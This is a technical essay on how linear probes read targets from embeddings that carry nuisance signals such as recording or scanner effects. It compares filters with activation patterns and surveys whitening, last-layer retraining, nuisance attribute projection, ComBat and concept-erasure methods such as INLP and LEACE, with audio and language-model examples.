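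The probe strongly suppresses the recording effect, which makes up 99% of the within-class variance of x₁ but only about 0.5% of the within-class variance of the score. But it doesn't do this in the way Hummel and colleagues describe, by giving little weight to features dominated by the recording. No feature is more dominated by the recording than x₂, and the probe gives it almost as much weight as x₁. A probe that ignored x₂ would be back at 63%.

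### Weights and activation patterns

Treating large weights as a sign of where ship type is represented would lead to the mistaken conclusion that x₂ holds about half of it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers against this mistake with nearly the same example, in which the second channel might pick up only the heartbeat. Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart from brain recordings and then interpret its weights as a map of the brain regions involved, and a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

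Haufe and colleagues call the weights a *filter*, because they must both amplify the signal and cancel whatever disturbs it. To see where the signal shows up, one needs the *activation pattern*, which describes how each feature varies with the probe's output s = w·x:

a = Cov(x) w / Var(s)

In the example, multiplying Σ by the weights (9.1, −9) gives 9.1 × 9.1 − 9 × 9 = 1.81 for x₁ and 9 × 9.1 − 9.1 × 9 = 0 for x₂. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly places ship type in x₁ alone. (Strictly, the formula uses the covariance of all the data, not the covariance within classes, but the direction is the same here.) With linear discriminant analysis, the pattern is always proportional to the difference between the class means, because multiplying by Σ cancels the Σ⁻¹ in the weights, so one can compute the pattern without training a probe.

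In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the weights are even more misleading, because the best classifier gives a channel with no information about the classes twice the weight of the informative one. They also simulated recordings from 64 channels in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and other noise 30%. The activation patterns correlated with the true layout of the signal at 0.96 to 0.99. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated with it at 0.44, and two common penalties on large weights raised this to 0.65 and 0.76. A penalty that sets most weights to zero does not solve the problem, since the remaining weights may still serve to cancel noise.

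The same problem affects Hummel and colleagues' deletion test, since setting x₂ to zero would cut accuracy to 63%.

An activation pattern also has limits, because it shows every feature that varies with the probe's output, whatever the reason. Haufe and colleagues note that if two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will also highlight channels that reflect the other. Similarly, if most tugs passed in summer, the pattern for "tug" would include features that respond to the season. If the probe reads the target poorly, its pattern will partly show whatever else affects the output.

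In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) applied the distinction to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took the embedding at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled each embedding by whether the second run gave the right answer. Linear probes predicted this label on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

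Across 150 such probes, the activation pattern and the difference between class means pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The probe weights had a median similarity to the pattern of only 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used class means rather than probe weights to build directions for changing the model's answers.

Work on image models makes the same distinction for "concept vectors", directions meant to represent a concept such as stripes. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) adds that weights are also unreliable because they depend on the scale of the features. Multiplying the informative feature by 1,000 shrinks its weight in proportion and turns the probe's direction away from that of the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) likewise presents the difference between class averages as an alternative to classifier weights,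 which tend to pick up spurious correlations. In brain research, converting weights to activation patterns has become routine. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for instance, uses activation patterns to compare brain regions because a decoder may give weight to a region with no relevant signal.

### When the cancellation works

#### The directions must differ

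In the example, the target moves the embedding along (1, 0) and the recording effect moves it along (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. Suppose the angle changes while everything else stays the same, including the recording effect's total variance of 18 across the two features. The best linear probe then reaches these accuracies:

| Angle between target and nuisance | Accuracy of the best probe |
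|---|---|
| 90° | 99.9% |
| 45° | 98.8% |
| 20° | 87% |
| 10° | 72% |
| 0° | 59% |

When a nuisance is very strong, a probe can use only the part of the target's effect that is perpendicular to the nuisance's effect. That part is sin θ times the whole, where θ is the angle between the two effects. The size of the nuisance matters much less than this angle. At 45 degrees, a recording effect a hundred times as large would barely lower the accuracy.

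Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles. This favours the view that training the probe is enough, but target and nuisance directions are not random. For example, a hydrophone that picks up low frequencies poorly changes the same part of the spectrum in which engines differ, so the effects of hydrophone and engine may well overlap.

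The nuisance must also affect the features in much the same way in new data. Suppose a new hydrophone halves the recording effect on x₂, so that x₂ = 0.5n + e₂. Subtracting 0.99x₂ then leaves about half of the effect in the score, and the same probe drops to 74%.

#### There must be enough separate recordings

A probe can learn to cancel a recording effect only if the effect varies within a class in the training data. Suppose the training data contain ten thousand clips from one tug recording with n = 2 and ten thousand from one tanker recording with n = −2. Within each class n never changes, so Σ contains only the small noise terms, and nothing in it indicates that n is a nuisance. The class means are (3, 2) and (−3, −2), and the weights point in the direction (3, 2). This probe correctly classifies essentially all the training clips but only 58% of clips from new recordings, and training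 on more clips from the same two recordings would not help.

In a large embedding, the number of recordings also limits how many kinds of nuisance a probe can learn to cancel. ShipsEar's 90 recordings fall into five classes, so their average embeddings can differ from their class means in at most 85 independent directions out of 768. That may be enough if recordings differ in only a few main ways, but if they differ in hundreds, a new recording will often vary in a direction the training data didn't cover.

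Language-model data have a similar structure, because embeddings from one chain of reasoning resemble each other. Mehrafarin and Konstas had 250 questions for most tasks, with an average of 185 embeddings per question in LLaMA. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. Although any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions, the median cosine similarity between the weights was only 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen. For the activation patterns, it was 0.99. The AUROC hardly varied from one fifth to another, so probes with different weights seem to have read out the target about equally well, which is one more reason not to interpret individual weights.

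#### The penalty on large weights must not undo it

With many features and limited data, people usually penalize large weights to stop the probe from fitting noise. In linear discriminant analysis, this means adding a number λ to the diagonal of Σ. The weights in the example become (9.1 + λ, −9). With λ = 1 the probe still reaches 96.9%, but with λ = 9 the weights are about (1, −0.5) and accuracy is 74%. As λ grows further, the weights approach (1, 0) and accuracy returns to 63%. A strong penalty turns the filter into the activation pattern, which shows where the target is but doesn't cancel anything. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies the same range of directions in language models, from a "probe end" with a small λ to a "mean-difference end" with a large one.

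Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* why the penalty does this. A probe needs large weights to produce a given change in the score along a direction in which embeddings vary little, and the penalty discourages large weights. The probe therefore relies more on directions with high variance, where a nuisance often dominates. In the example, the useful direction is roughly x₁ − x₂, which has about a thirtieth of the variance of x₁ + x₂.

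Their remedy is *whitening*, a linear transformation that makes the features uncorrelated and the embeddings vary equally in all directions. The penalty then treats all directions alike. In the example, the ratio of the original weights would stay at 1 to −0.99 however strong the penalty was. Whitening requires no labels for the nuisance, or even knowledge that a nuisance exists.

Holstege and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training data, about 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a classifier can do well by using the background. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier does worst. Whitening raised it by 13.5 percentage points over the untreated embeddings and by 23.6 points over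 standardization, a common default that rescales each feature to the same variance but leaves the correlations between features in place. Standardization therefore lowered worst-group accuracy by about ten points compared with the untreated embeddings.

Whitening also helped on a dataset of celebrity photographs, but not significantly on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task there is to say whether one sentence contradicts the other, follows from it or does neither, and the nuisance is the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Whitening relies on the nuisance occupying the directions of greatest variance, which isn't guaranteed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need it for the task anyway.

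When there are about as many features as training examples, some directions appear to have almost no variance, and whitening also greatly amplifies the noise in them. Plain whitening did poorly in this situation in Holstege and colleagues' simulations, so they used a corrected estimate of the covariance, which adjusts the variance along each direction.

The best direction also depends on its use. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) tests a series of directions from the filter to the activation pattern for handling an unwanted concept, and its results on Waterbirds improve steadily as the direction approaches the pattern. But the filter is far better for reading out a target despite a strong nuisance, as in the example.

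### Retraining only the last layer

The formula also shows that if the recording effect is higher on average for tugs, it becomes part of the difference between class means, so using it helps the probe separate the classes. With a correlation of 0.9 between n and y in the training data, the best weights in the example are about (1, −0.69). A probe with these weights is almost always right on similar data but only 84% accurate on data without that correlation. The obvious remedy is to train on data in which every combination of target and nuisance is equally common.

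Kirichenko and colleagues did this with networks that had already learned to rely on a nuisance. They trained a whole network in the ordinary way on unbalanced data, discarded its last layer, and froze the rest. They then fitted a new last layer, a linear probe, by logistic regression on the embeddings of a smaller balanced set. Besides Waterbirds and MultiNLI, they used CelebA, where the target is blond hair and the nuisance is gender, and CivilComments, where the target is whether an online comment is toxic and the nuisance is whether it mentions groups such as women or Muslims.

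| | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Accuracy on the worst groups rises a lot, but in most cases average accuracy falls by a few points because the nuisance no longer helps with the common combinations. Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with group labels for every training example, reached 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the worst groups of the four collections. Retraining a single layer did about as well on three of them.

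Kirichenko and colleagues also tested directly whether the networks had learned to recognise the birds. They trained one network on data in which bird and background always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94.0% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained on balanced data scored 94.7% on the same grey images. The first network's representation therefore contained the information about the bird, but its last layer failed to use it on the ordinary images.

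Training the probe is not always enough. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck, the target, in the bottom half. When the digit matched the target in every training image, even a balanced probe could not recover the target well from the embeddings. The digit was easy to learn and always predicted the label, so the network could fit the training data while learning little about vehicles. A general-purpose model such as BEATS was never trained on the confounded labels, so its embeddings avoid this problem, though they may represent the target poorly for other reasons.

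Later work has shown that most of the benefit of retraining comes from the balanced data. Some earlier studies had found that retraining the last layer helped even when the new data were as unbalanced as the old. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They first suspected that retraining had an advantage of its own, related to how networks compress their training examples, but their experiments did not support this. They then varied the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately for the original training and the retraining.

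Retraining the last layer helped significantly only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original data, and it did harm when they were less balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the worst-group accuracy of a retrained last layer had a correlation above 0.9 with that of a whole network trained at the same level of balance. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to procedures that had balanced the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the original network got wrong. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

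Balanced data may not be enough either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group performance but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening the embeddings before retraining on balanced data improved worst-group performance further on Waterbirds, though not significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI. So at least on Waterbirds, a balanced probe still relied too heavily on high-variance directions.

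All this weakens the claim that training *alone* is enough. Balancing the data requires knowing what the nuisance is, having a record of it for at least some examples, and finding enough examples of the rare combinations of target and nuisance. This is often feasible when the nuisance is the scanner or the hospital, harder when it is the weather at sea, and impossible when nobody has thought of the nuisance.

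### The embedding stays the same

Training a probe doesn't change the embedding, however little the nuisance affects the probe's output. In the two-feature example, the recording effect mostly cancels in the output of the ship-type probe, but a second probe can still predict the effect from x₂ alone with an R² of 0.99.

If that number is all anyone uses, this may not matter. But people who store embeddings often use them for other purposes. A search for similar clips will still favour clips from the same recording, as it did with BEATS. A hospital that shares embeddings of its scans also shares whatever they contain about the scanner and the patient. And someone who trains a new probe on the same embeddings, say for the ship's speed, has to cancel the recording effect again. That requires another set of labelled examples from enough separate recordings.

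## The view that the nuisance should be removed from the embedding

People who hold this view want to remove the nuisance once, from the embeddings, instead of leaving everyone who trains a probe to deal with it. Many users of stored embeddings will not know which scanner or recorder the data came from.

The earlier two-feature example shows what removal can offer. There, x₁ = y + n + e₁ and x₂ = n + e₂, where y is the ship type and n the recording effect. The recording effect moves embeddings along the direction (1, 1). To delete that direction, one subtracts the average of the two features from each of them, which leaves

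x₁′ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 = (y + e₁ − e₂)/2

and x₂′ = −x₁′. The recording effect is gone, and x₁′ alone gives the right ship type 98.7% of the time, compared with 63% for x₁. A search for similar clips would now favour ships of the same type. Even the probe trained on a single tug recording and a single tanker recording, which was right for only 58% of clips from new recordings, would reach 98.7%.

Finding the direction (1, 1) requires several recordings of the same ship, since these differ only in the recording effect and noise. Nobody has to label the ship types, and the recordings can come from another collection. A probe, by contrast, can learn to cancel only what varies in its own labelled training data.

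### Subtracting the microphone from a voice

The idea of removing the nuisance is older than today's embeddings. A speaker-verification system decides whether two recordings are of the same person, and a change of telephone handset or line can make the same person sound like someone else. *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition* (Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell, 2004) addressed this problem, and work of this kind led to a method called nuisance attribute projection (NAP).

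Vesnicer and Mihelič (2008), in *The Likelihood Ratio Decision Criterion for Nuisance Attribute Projection*, describe it step by step. Their systems represented a recording by a very long vector M, made by fitting a mixture of typically 512 or 2,048 bell-shaped distributions to short-term features of the sound and stringing their means together. They assume that M differs from the vector M₀ of an average voice by a speaker part S and a channel part C:

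M − M₀ = S + C

There is a physical reason to expect this. A telephone line filters the sound, and in the cepstral features that these systems used, which come from the logarithm of the spectrum, filtering amounts to adding something to the features. The procedure is then:

1. Compute M for many recordings, with several recordings per speaker.
2. Average the vectors of each speaker, so that the channel effects largely cancel out.
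3. Subtract each speaker's average from that speaker's vectors. What remains is mostly channel.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the few directions in which these remainders vary most, and make them the columns of a matrix U.
5. For any new recording, estimate the channel part as C = UUᵀ(M − M₀) and subtract it.

None of the steps requires knowing which handset a recording came from. The remainders in step 3 are the same within-class variation that discriminant analysis puts into Σ, with the speaker as the class. Discriminant analysis reduces the weight of every direction according to its variance, while NAP deletes the few directions with the most variance and leaves the rest unchanged.

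The method depends on the channel affecting only a few directions. Vesnicer and Mihelič argue that this must be roughly true, since otherwise a change of telephone could make one speaker look like another. They also admit that nobody had given explicit evidence for the sum S + C, although most of the best systems relied on it.

*Analyzing speaker verification embedding extractors and back-ends under language and channel mismatch* (Silnova, Stafylakis and colleagues, 2022) applied NAP to 256-dimensional neural embeddings. It compared deleting directions associated with gender, language or source dataset with deleting the two directions of greatest variance. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false-match and false-rejection rates are equal. The fine-tuned network had extra training on ten-second segments.

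| Deleted from the embedding | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.16% | 10.02% |
| Two directions of greatest variance | 10.07% | 9.94% |
| Gender | 9.71% | 8.51% |
| Language | 9.90% | 9.48% |
| Dataset | 10.12% | 9.58% |

Deleting gender helped most. Every comparison in this test was between two people of the same gender, so gender could only add noise. In a system that also had to compare men with women, gender would help to tell people apart, and deleting it might do harm. Whoever removes a nuisance for all later users therefore has to guess what those users will need. Silnova and colleagues could not clearly explain why the gain was so much larger after fine-tuning.

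### Adjusting each site's mean and spread

ComBat takes a different approach, which requires knowing where each sample came from. Statisticians developed it for gene-expression data from separate laboratory batches, and brain-imaging researchers later adopted it for scans from several sites. It treats each feature separately and models its value as

x = α + βc + γ + δε

Here α is the overall average, c stands for characteristics to preserve, such as age or diagnosis, and ε is individual variation. The site shifts the feature by γ and stretches its variation by δ. ComBat estimates these numbers and undoes the site's part:

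x′ = α + βc + (x − α − βc − γ)/δ

If we ignore c, a scan one standard deviation above its site's average ends up one standard deviation above the common average. Estimates of γ and δ from a small site are unreliable, so ComBat pulls each feature's estimates toward the typical values across that site's features.

ComBat also corrects the spread, so it can handle a scanner that exaggerates differences as well as one that adds a constant. But it works feature by feature, so it does not correct differences between sites in how features vary together. It also cannot adjust a scan from a new site until that site has enough scans to estimate its γ and δ.

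### Erasing a property so that no linear probe can find it

Language researchers have mostly had a stricter aim, known as *concept erasure*. They want to remove a property, often gender, so that no linear probe can recover it from the embeddings at all.

#### Deleting one probe after another

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear probe for the nuisance, deletes the direction of the probe's weights from the embeddings, trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until the probes fail. With weights θ, each round multiplies the embeddings by

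I − θθᵀ/(θᵀθ)

where I is the identity matrix.

INLP tends to delete too much, because a probe's weights are a filter and do not point in the direction in which the nuisance moves the embedding. In the ship example, the best linear predictor of the recording effect has weights proportional to (0.1, 1.1), since x₂ is the cleaner measure of it. Deleting this direction leaves only the combination

1.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ = 1.1y + n + noise

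The recording effect remains at full strength, and a new probe can predict it with an R² of 0.87. A second round deletes this combination too, which leaves nothing of the embedding, including the ship type. Deleting (1, 1), the activation pattern of the recording effect, would have removed the effect in one round.

#### Erasure as a game

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) proved in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that INLP has this flaw in linear regression. They described erasure as a game in which one side deletes k directions and the other fits the best linear predictor of the nuisance to what remains. When the nuisance is a single number predicted by regression, the best direction to delete is the vector of covariances between the features and the nuisance, and deleting that one direction is enough.

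They found no such formula for classification. Searching for the best deletion is hard because a projection either deletes a direction or keeps it whole. Their method, R-LACE, therefore allows partial deletions during the search. It alternates between improving the predictor and adjusting the deletion to make the predictor worse.

They tested both methods on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They used embeddings from the language model BERT, after reducing each embedding to 300 numbers.

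| | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| R-LACE, one direction deleted | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| INLP, one direction deleted | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions deleted | 53.2% | 71.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. R-LACE reduced gender prediction to that level by deleting one direction, and the profession probe lost almost no accuracy. INLP had to delete a third of the embedding, and the profession probe's accuracy fell by seven points.

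Ravfogel and colleagues also tried to keep gender out of the embeddings during training. They trained BERT to predict professions while making an adversary, a second classifier attached to it, fail at predicting gender. The adversary ended up close to chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished embeddings still identified gender 99% of the time, so making one probe fail during training is evidently much easier than removing the information.

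#### LEACE

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) replaces the search with an exact formula. The formula is based on a theorem that a linear predictor of a property can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the property's groups have the same mean embedding. Embeddings that meet this condition have *linear guardedness* for the property.

One half of the proof relies on common training losses being convex in the prediction. Convexity makes a linear predictor's average loss over a group at least as large as its loss on the group's mean embedding. If all groups have the same mean, the predictor's output at that mean is the same for every group, so always guessing that output does at least as well as the predictor. The other half shows that if the means differ, a linear predictor can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss, the loss used in logistic regression, than the best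 constant guess by adding small weights in a suitable direction to that guess.

The theorem covers convex losses, which do not include accuracy. Suppose two groups are the same size. One always has the value 0, while the other has −1 three quarters of the time and 3 the rest of the time. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing, but a threshold at −0.5 separates the groups with 87.5% accuracy. "No linear predictor" therefore refers to predictors judged by their training loss, and someone who picks a threshold by hand may still find the property.

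The group means are equal exactly when every feature has zero covariance with the group labels. Many linear transformations achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean embedding and W is the whitening transformation Σ^(−1/2). Σ is now the covariance of all the embeddings, not the within-class covariance. P projects onto the directions in which the whitened embeddings covary with the nuisance, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

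For example, an embedding might consist of two uncorrelated numbers with mean zero and variances 4 and 1, so that Σ = diag(4, 1). If the nuisance is +1 or −1 equally often and has covariance 0.4 with each number, the mean embedding is (0.4, 0.4) when the nuisance is +1 and (−0.4, −0.4) when it is −1.

1. Whitening halves x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged. The covariances with the nuisance become (0.2, 0.4).
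2. Projecting the whitened embedding onto that direction gives (0.1x₁ + 0.4x₂, 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂).
3. Undoing the whitening doubles the first coordinate, so both coordinates are now 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂.
4. LEACE subtracts 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂ from both x₁ and x₂.

For the group mean (0.4, 0.4), the amount subtracted is 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.4, which moves that mean to (0, 0). The other group's mean also moves there. The mean squared change is 2 × (0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1) = 1.6. An orthogonal projection, which deletes the direction (1, 1), subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ from both coordinates. This also makes the means equal, but the mean squared change is 2 × (0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1) = 2.5.

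Both methods subtract along (1, 1) but estimate the amount to subtract differently. LEACE relies mostly on x₂ because x₁ varies more for reasons unrelated to the nuisance. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, LEACE measures the nuisance with the filter and subtracts it along the activation pattern, while INLP uses the filter for both steps.

The size of the change matters mainly when something built for the original embeddings has to use the edited ones, such as an existing probe or the later layers of the network. A new linear probe trained without a penalty on large weights would do equally well after either edit in this example. LEACE leaves the embedding (0.8(x₁ − x₂), −0.2(x₁ − x₂)), the orthogonal projection leaves (0.5(x₁ − x₂), −0.5(x₁ − x₂)), and both contain only the difference x₁ − x₂. The same holds in any number of dimensions when two methods delete exactly the directions of covariance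 with the nuisance.

*LEACE* compares its method with an orthogonal projection by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 30B, the error in predicting text rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.16 with the orthogonal projection. Deleting random directions had no effect. Part of the gap between the two methods may be due to the average embedding, which LEACE preserves and this orthogonal projection did not.

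LEACE deletes at most k − 1 directions for a property with k groups. With 18 parts of speech, it deleted 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 and still left parts of speech somewhat predictable.

The results on the biographies offer less support for the idea that later users need not worry. LEACE brought a linear probe for gender down to chance, and an existing profession classifier scored 77.3% on the edited embeddings, down from 79.3%. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But a new profession classifier fitted to the edited embeddings had an accuracy of 78.1% and a gap of 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, because men and women can have equal mean embeddings overall and still differ within each profession.

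#### When the group is known

*LEACE* also gives a formula for cases where the group of every embedding is known at the time of use, which subtracts the group's mean and adds the overall mean. In the two-number example, this changes the embedding by 0.32, a fifth of the change LEACE makes, because the nuisance is known and doesn't have to be estimated from the embedding. The formula is ComBat's correction of the mean, but it doesn't adjust the spread, preserve chosen characteristics or pool across features.

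Standard LEACE needs labels only for fitting, so it can process later embeddings of unknown origin. But its guarantee covers only the groups used in fitting. An eraser fitted to hospitals A and B makes their mean embeddings equal, but the mean for hospital C may still differ.

The choice of nuisance also matters for the ship recordings. Each recording has a single ship type, so giving all recordings the same mean embedding would give all ship types the same mean, and a linear probe for ship type would learn nothing. A better option, following NAP, is to treat only the differences between recordings of the *same* ship as the nuisance.

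### Instrument recognition across two datasets

None of these results shows whether removal helps a probe in new conditions. Wang, Richard and McFee (2023), in *Transfer Learning and Bias Correction with Pre-trained Audio Embeddings*, tested this on instrument recognition with two collections of clips. IRMAS has 6,705 three-second clips, each labelled with its main instrument, and OpenMIC has 20,000 ten-second clips, with labels for whether particular instruments are present. They trained a separate logistic regression for each of the ten instruments in both collections, using embeddings from three frozen networks. VGGish (128 numbers per embedding) and YAMNet (1,024) were trained to classify sounds, and OpenL3 (512) was trained to match sounds with video.

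The table gives the average AUROC over the ten instruments before any removal.

| Training data → test data | VGGish | OpenL3 | YAMNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMAS → IRMAS | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.947 |
| OpenMIC → IRMAS | 0.828 | 0.806 | 0.850 |
| OpenMIC → OpenMIC | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.897 |
| IRMAS → OpenMIC | 0.838 | 0.801 | 0.855 |

Every network did worse when the training data came from the other collection. OpenL3 lost the most, 0.127 on IRMAS and 0.070 on OpenMIC, although it was second best when trained and tested on IRMAS.

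Wang and colleagues suspected that the instrument classifiers relied on features that differed between the collections. They used linear discriminant analysis to find the weights w that best separated IRMAS from OpenMIC, and computed the cosine similarity between w and each instrument classifier's weights. By this measure VGGish was the most sensitive to the dataset and YAMNet the least. They then scaled w to length 1, replaced every embedding x by

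(I − wwᵀ)x

and trained the instrument classifiers again. This requires only knowing which collection each clip came from.

It made almost no difference. Across the three networks and both directions of transfer, the largest change in AUROC was 0.002. The team then tried several variations:

- finding a separate dataset direction for each instrument;
- deleting up to four directions, one for each musical genre;
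- first expanding the embeddings into four times as many nonlinear features.

Without the nonlinear features, the changes ranged from −0.005 to +0.005. The largest gain overall was 0.017, for OpenL3 trained on IRMAS and tested on OpenMIC, but the nonlinear features alone produced 0.011 of it.

This experiment was not a good test of removal. The weights w are a filter, as in INLP, so deleting them leaves the two collections with different mean embeddings unless w points along the difference between the means. If the means differ, a new linear probe could still tell the collections apart, by the LEACE theorem. Wang and colleagues do not report checking whether one could.

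AUROC is also a poor measure of how much removal helps. If OpenMIC embeddings differ from IRMAS embeddings by a fixed vector, an IRMAS classifier's score changes by the same amount for every OpenMIC clip, so the ranking of the clips and the AUROC stay the same. Wang and colleagues had good reason to choose AUROC, because it does not depend on thresholds or class proportions, which varied between the collections. But a constant shift causes errors by pushing scores across a threshold, which does not affect AUROC, so the drop in AUROC from 0.933 to 0.806 must have other causes.

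Some of those causes are not nuisances in the embedding. The organ classifiers failed badly across collections. In IRMAS the organ appears only in pop, rock, jazz and blues, where it is probably electric, while OpenMIC has many classical recordings, which are more likely to feature a pipe organ. The labeling rules also differ, since IRMAS labels only the main instrument. Removing dataset information from the embeddings would fix neither problem. Training data was also scarce, with 177 to 578 clips per instrument, in most cases fewer than the number of dimensions in OpenL3.

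### How audio effects move an embedding

Two collections differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to know what to remove. In *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pre-trained Audio Embeddings to Common Effects*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) created the nuisance themselves. They changed the loudness of IRMAS clips, cut off high frequencies (low-pass filtering), added reverberation, or reduced the number of bits per sample (bitcrushing). They applied each effect at a range of strengths so they could follow one clip's embedding as the effect grew. The embeddings came from OpenL3, CLAP and PANNs, a network for recognising sounds.

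For each effect and instrument, they looked for the single direction in the embedding space that best tracked the effect's strength. The table gives the squared rank correlation between the effect's strength and the embedding's position along that direction, averaged over instruments.

| | Low-pass filtering | Reverberation | Bitcrushing | Loudness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenL3 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
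| PANNs | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| CLAP | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

So one direction can usually be used to estimate how strong the effect is, but the effect may also move embeddings in other directions. For example, stronger reverberation might always raise one feature slightly while moving the other features a long way, in directions that depend on the music. The first feature would track the reverberation perfectly, but deleting it would remove hardly any of the movement.

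Deng and colleagues conclude that the effects behave this way. In two-dimensional plots, individual clips often moved along fairly straight paths, but in different directions. They also found the best tracking direction for each clip separately and showed that these directions spread over many dimensions.

The analysis of separate clips is weaker evidence than it seems. The correlation was perfect for every clip, effect and network, as one would expect with so few points per clip. With about a dozen bit depths and at least 512 dimensions, some direction will put almost any set of embeddings in the right order. Directions fitted to so few points would differ between clips even if the effect moved all clips in the same way. The share of the actual movement that a few principal components account for would be more informative. The team computed those components but did not report that share.

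They then deleted directions chosen by several methods from the embeddings, trained instrument classifiers on clean clips and tested them on altered ones, and vice versa. Deleting a filter, either the direction that best tracked the effect or the discriminant direction between clean and altered clips, had virtually no impact in most cases. Deleting the *average displacement*, the mean difference between altered and clean embeddings, often raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.01, but in other cases lowered it by as much or left it unchanged. Deleting the main principal component of the displacements, or several directions at once, gave similar results, though AUROC fell more often. The classifiers usually remained sensitive to the effects.

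The average displacement is an activation pattern, so this is a fairer test of removal than the one with two datasets. AUROC still cannot measure the benefit of cancelling a shift that all clips share. But the classifiers still lost AUROC as the effects grew stronger, so much of the loss must come from changes that differ from clip to clip, which subtracting a fixed vector cannot undo.

Low-pass filtering makes the contrast with speaker recognition clear, because it is the kind of thing a telephone line does to a voice. In cepstral features it adds roughly the same vector to every sound, which is why NAP had a good chance of working. A deep network applies many nonlinear steps to the sound, and nothing in its training requires the same filter to shift a cello and a trumpet in the same way. Whether it does so can be measured. If dᵢ is the displacement of clip i and d̄ is the average displacement,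 then

|d̄|² / average of |dᵢ|²

is the share of the squared movement that a single fixed shift explains. It equals 1 if all clips move identically and is close to 0 if they move in unrelated directions. Someone replacing a hydrophone could compute it by recording the same passing ships with the old and the new device side by side, before deciding whether a linear correction is worth attempting.

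## The view that distances between embeddings show what a model encodes

Researchers who measure how far a new hydrophone moves each clip's embedding treat distance as meaningful. Some go further and judge what a model encodes mainly by which embeddings lie close together. If a model places tissue images from the same hospital close together regardless of disease, they would say it mainly encodes the hospital, even if a trained probe can still identify the disease.

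The main argument for this view is that many practical uses of embeddings depend on the distances between them. A search for similar images returns the closest embeddings, a clustering algorithm groups close ones, and a classifier with only a few labelled examples often assigns a new embedding to the class with the nearest average. If a pathologist searches for similar tumours and instead gets slides from the same laboratory, it doesn't help that someone could train a probe to tell the tumours apart.

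Distances also need no training. A successful probe may have learned part of the task from its own labels, but if the closest embeddings share a disease, their closeness can't come from later training. Similarly, in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) relied mainly on nearest neighbours because they wanted to measure the quality of the embeddings without the help of a complex model on top.

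### Three ways to use distances

A *k-nearest-neighbour classifier* finds the k labelled embeddings closest to a new embedding, usually by cosine similarity, and predicts their most common label. One can also count how many of the k neighbours share a given property, without predicting a label.

*Principal components* are the directions in which embeddings vary most, ranked by their variance. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen embeddings is twice the total variance, so the first components account for most of that distance. Researchers often plot the first two to visualize the embedding space.

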